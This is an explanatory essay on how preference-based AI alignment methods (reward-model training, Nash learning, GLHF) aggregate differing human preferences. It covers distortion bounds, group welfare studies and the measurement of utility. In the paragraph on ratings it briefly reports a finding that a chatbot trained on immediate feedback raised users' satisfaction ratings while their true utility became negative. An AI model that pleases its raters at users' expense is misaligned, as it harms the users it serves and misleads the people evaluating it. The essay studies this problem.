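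Some loss remains because the choice curve flattens as the utility gap widens. Suppose that 60% of users get a utility of 0.1 from response A and nothing from B, while 40% get nothing from A and 1 from B. Average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. At β = 10, the 60% choose A 73% of the time, so A wins only 44% of all comparisons and any majority-based method picks B. At β = 20, they choose A 88% of the time, so A wins 53% of comparisons and the method picks A, which delivers less than a sixth of the achievable utility. The outcome is worse at the higher β because the majority's more consistent choices obscure how little they gain from A.

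### Standard training and Nash learning

*Distortion of AI Alignment* compares standard reward-based training with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the reward model. The goal of Nash learning is a model whose responses no other permitted model would beat in expected majority margin. Without further constraints, such a model is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers require the trained model to stay close to the starting model, which rules out some good mixtures of responses. The table gives the worst-case results for large β and unlimited comparisons.

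| Setting | Standard training | Nash learning | Lower limit for any method with one comparison per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of responses allowed | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Model must stay close to its starting point | Grows at least exponentially with β, or has no limit | About β/2 | About β/2 |

How the developer samples pairs determines whether the bottom-left entry is exponential or unlimited. Direct preference optimisation, the method used in PRISM-X, has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis.

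The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. Let u be a user's utility for the trained model's response and v their utility for a response from the best permitted model. The user's chance of preferring the first minus their chance of preferring the second is never more than

2β × (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = [1 / (1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2] / β

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest and ℓ is its average slope when β × (the gap) runs from 0 to β. Under Nash learning, no permitted model beats the trained one on average, so the average of the left side is at least zero. The average of u is then at least 4ℓ times the average of v, and the distortion is at most

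1 / (4ℓ) = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. No method can guarantee a lower value from one comparison per user, because populations with different average utilities can produce exactly the same choices.

Many repeated comparisons from the same person would remove this obstacle, because they would reveal the person's utilities up to a constant, and the distortion could then fall to 1. Collecting more comparisons per person isn't enough if the method ignores who made them. The lower limit on distortion still applies to Borda, maximal lotteries and most other reasonable rules.

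All of this assumes that β is the same for everyone, which makes people's utilities comparable by treating those who answer more consistently as caring more. But inconsistency can also come from haste or confusion, and annotators differ in how inconsistent they are. A careless person with strong feelings can therefore give the same answers as a careful person with mild ones.

### A defence of standard training

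*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies standard training with a cap on extreme rewards. It finds that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those that the starting model tends to produce. The loss is therefore a weaker reason to abandon reward models than it first appears. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both the reply and the original paper.

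The structure of standard training makes this plausible. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, training changes the probability of each response according to

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(k × reward)

where k sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The starting probabilities come from the model, while the rewards depend on which rivals each response met in the data. When those two sources differ, the exponential can magnify rewards that are a poor guide to the choices the model actually faces.

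Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch between the data and the starting model's output by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. In what they consider a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B instead of exponentially. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, so standard training has the best possible order of growth.

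This greatly weakens the general case against standard training. The earlier result still holds for mismatched data, but developers can often avoid the mismatch by collecting comparisons between the starting model's own answers, as AlpacaFarm did. PRISM-X, by contrast, tuned its models on choices among the responses of 21 language models. When the data are matched, standard training and Nash learning differ in theory by only a constant factor, and the theory gives little indication of which would do better with ordinary users.

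### Worst cases and measured losses

A distortion bound limits how much welfare a method can lose on any population, even one that nobody anticipated or that was constructed to exploit the method's weakness. An average result on a synthetic population shows how much welfare the method loses if real users resemble that population. A method with a poor worst case may lose almost nothing in practice, and a method that does well on 2,000 simulated users may fail on users unlike any the generator produces.

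*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured how large the difference can be. It used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test and treated the rescaled ratings as utilities. The training data were simulated, with one pairwise choice per person, and each method's welfare was computed from the ratings of people held out from training. In the main test, choices always followed the ratings, with ties broken at random, which makes β infinite and means that the theory gives no guarantee.

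The study compared Nash learning with its own method, GLHF, which can serve different mixtures of options to people in different groups. It also tested GLHF with everyone in a single group, and an untrained mixture that served each coffee equally often. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and the others were defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The table shows the distortion in whichever group fared worst, averaged over many runs. A parallel study used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas.

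| Method | Coffee, human ratings | Answers, simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mixture, untrained | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The measured losses are small even where no finite bound exists. At β = 4 with unlimited data, GLHF's upper bound on distortion is about 2.1 for every group, while its worst group in the coffee study had a distortion of 1.09. These figures are consistent because the bound must also hold for much less favourable populations.

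Nash learning has the best possible guarantee on average welfare across the population. On human ratings, it raised that average but lowered welfare in several groups, and it served its worst-off group less well than the untrained mixture did. A developer who cares about the worst-off group therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

The three trained methods come in the same order in both columns, while the untrained mixture falls from second place to last. The options differed between the columns as well, so this comparison doesn't test human against simulated ratings. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and an equal mixture gave one of them a third of the time. Brodkey and colleagues also built each simulated respondent by combining ratings drawn separately from the same persona, so only the persona linked a respondent's ratings of different answers.

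The coffee study is a good model for testing welfare claims because it uses real people's tastes and its welfare scores don't depend on the choices used in training. However, it had to simulate those choices, so it can't show how well the methods would work if people sometimes chose, for reasons other than random error, a coffee they would rate lower.

### Utilities from individual human choices

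Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take the opposite approach and model utility through people's choices. They illustrate the welfare effects of several aggregation methods with human preferences in four areas: who should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, which language-model response is better, and whom to save in trolley problems. The disagreements in these data are real, and those about kidneys and donated food concern decisions with serious consequences.

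The model is linear, as in linear social choice, and gives each person a separate set of weights on an option's features. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Using individual weights avoids the problem of single anonymous comparisons, provided that people make enough choices for a researcher to estimate those weights.

A trained model then makes decisions of its own, and its benefit to person n is the average over those decisions of

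(n's utility for the first option − n's utility for the second) × (chance that the model picks the first − 1/2)

Welfare is measured relative to a coin toss between the two options. If the model picks the first option 90% of the time, a person who values it 2 points more than the second gains 0.8 points, and a person who values the second 1 point more loses 0.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single vector, which they call the model's impact, summarises all these effects. A person's welfare is the dot product of that vector and their weights.

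This makes the best model comparatively simple to find. To maximise total welfare, a developer averages everyone's weights and follows the average as decisively as possible. The developer can also use the same framework to limit how much any person or group loses, maximise the welfare of the worst-off person, or find the effect of letting a randomly chosen person decide. Unlike distortion, which is a single figure for the whole population, this approach shows who gains and who loses.

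The welfare figures still rest on assumptions that researchers can't verify from the choices. Linearity is the least troubling, because researchers can add features to capture more complicated tastes, and Wojtowicz and colleagues test it on their data. Comparing utilities between people is harder. If one person chooses patient X over patient Y 73% of the time and another chooses Y over X 95% of the time, the formula gives the first a utility gap of about 1 and the second a gap of about 3, so total welfare is higher with Y. But the second person may care three times as much, or may just be more attentive.

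More data would not show whether a person's choices reflect high reliability or strong utilities. If people differ in reliability, their choices depend only on reliability multiplied by utility. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction the same, so a model can predict held-out choices perfectly and still have the wrong welfare weights. Comparing methods by estimated utilities is also partly circular. If the same estimates define the best model and measure its welfare, the method that maximises their sum will come first by construction.

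### Gambles, ratings and money

Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that if each person's and society's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) relies on the same theorem but notes that its own utilities describe definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's describe gambles. This matters because utilities estimated from how often people choose one response over another need not match those estimated from their attitudes to risk.

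Questions about gambles could at least reveal more than ballots do. Suppose a researcher offers the annotators at 0 either response B for certain or a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. If their utility is minus distance, the lottery is worth −0.6 and B is worth −1, so they take the lottery. If it is minus squared distance, the lottery is worth −1.8 and B is still worth −1, so they take B. Their choice distinguishes two utility functions that produce the same rankings. It would not show how much one annotator's utility should count relative to another's, and changing that weight was enough to change the best response from A to B in the earlier table.

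Ratings are easier to collect. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, treated feeling thermometer scores from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984 as utilities, and compared the average utility of the winners under approval voting and a Condorcet method. Green-Armytage and colleagues later did much the same with more data. Unlike rankings, ratings contain information about how strong preferences are, although people use the scale differently. These differences matter less when ratings and rankings agree, as in PRISM-X, where average ratings put the four models in the same order as the rankings did.

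People may misjudge what is good for them, and rescaling their ratings would not correct this. *RLHS* (2025) found that as standard training of a chatbot on immediate feedback progressed, users' satisfaction ratings rose steadily while their true utility fell sharply and eventually became negative. A welfare comparison based on ratings given straight after a response would have shown an improvement. Where advice has consequences, it would be better to ask people again once they know how things turned out, though this is slower and of little use for matters of taste.

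Willingness to pay puts everyone on a common scale and, if people really have to pay, gives them a reason not to exaggerate. But it measures wealth as well as strength of preference. Suppose one person would pay $30 for response A over B, and two others would each pay $10 for B over A. The total favours A by $30 to $20. But if the first person is so much richer that a dollar means only a quarter as much to them, their $30 is equivalent to $7.50 from the others, and B is better. Giving everyone the same budget of points to spend would remove the effect of wealth, but it would assume that everyone has the same amount at stake.

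Some welfare comparisons need none of these measures. All five annotators prefer B to C, so B gives more total utility than C whatever their utility functions and however the annotators are weighted. Human rankings alone are therefore enough to show that a method that picks C loses welfare. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much weight to give the minority's dislike of A, and synthetic data can only show what follows from each weighting.
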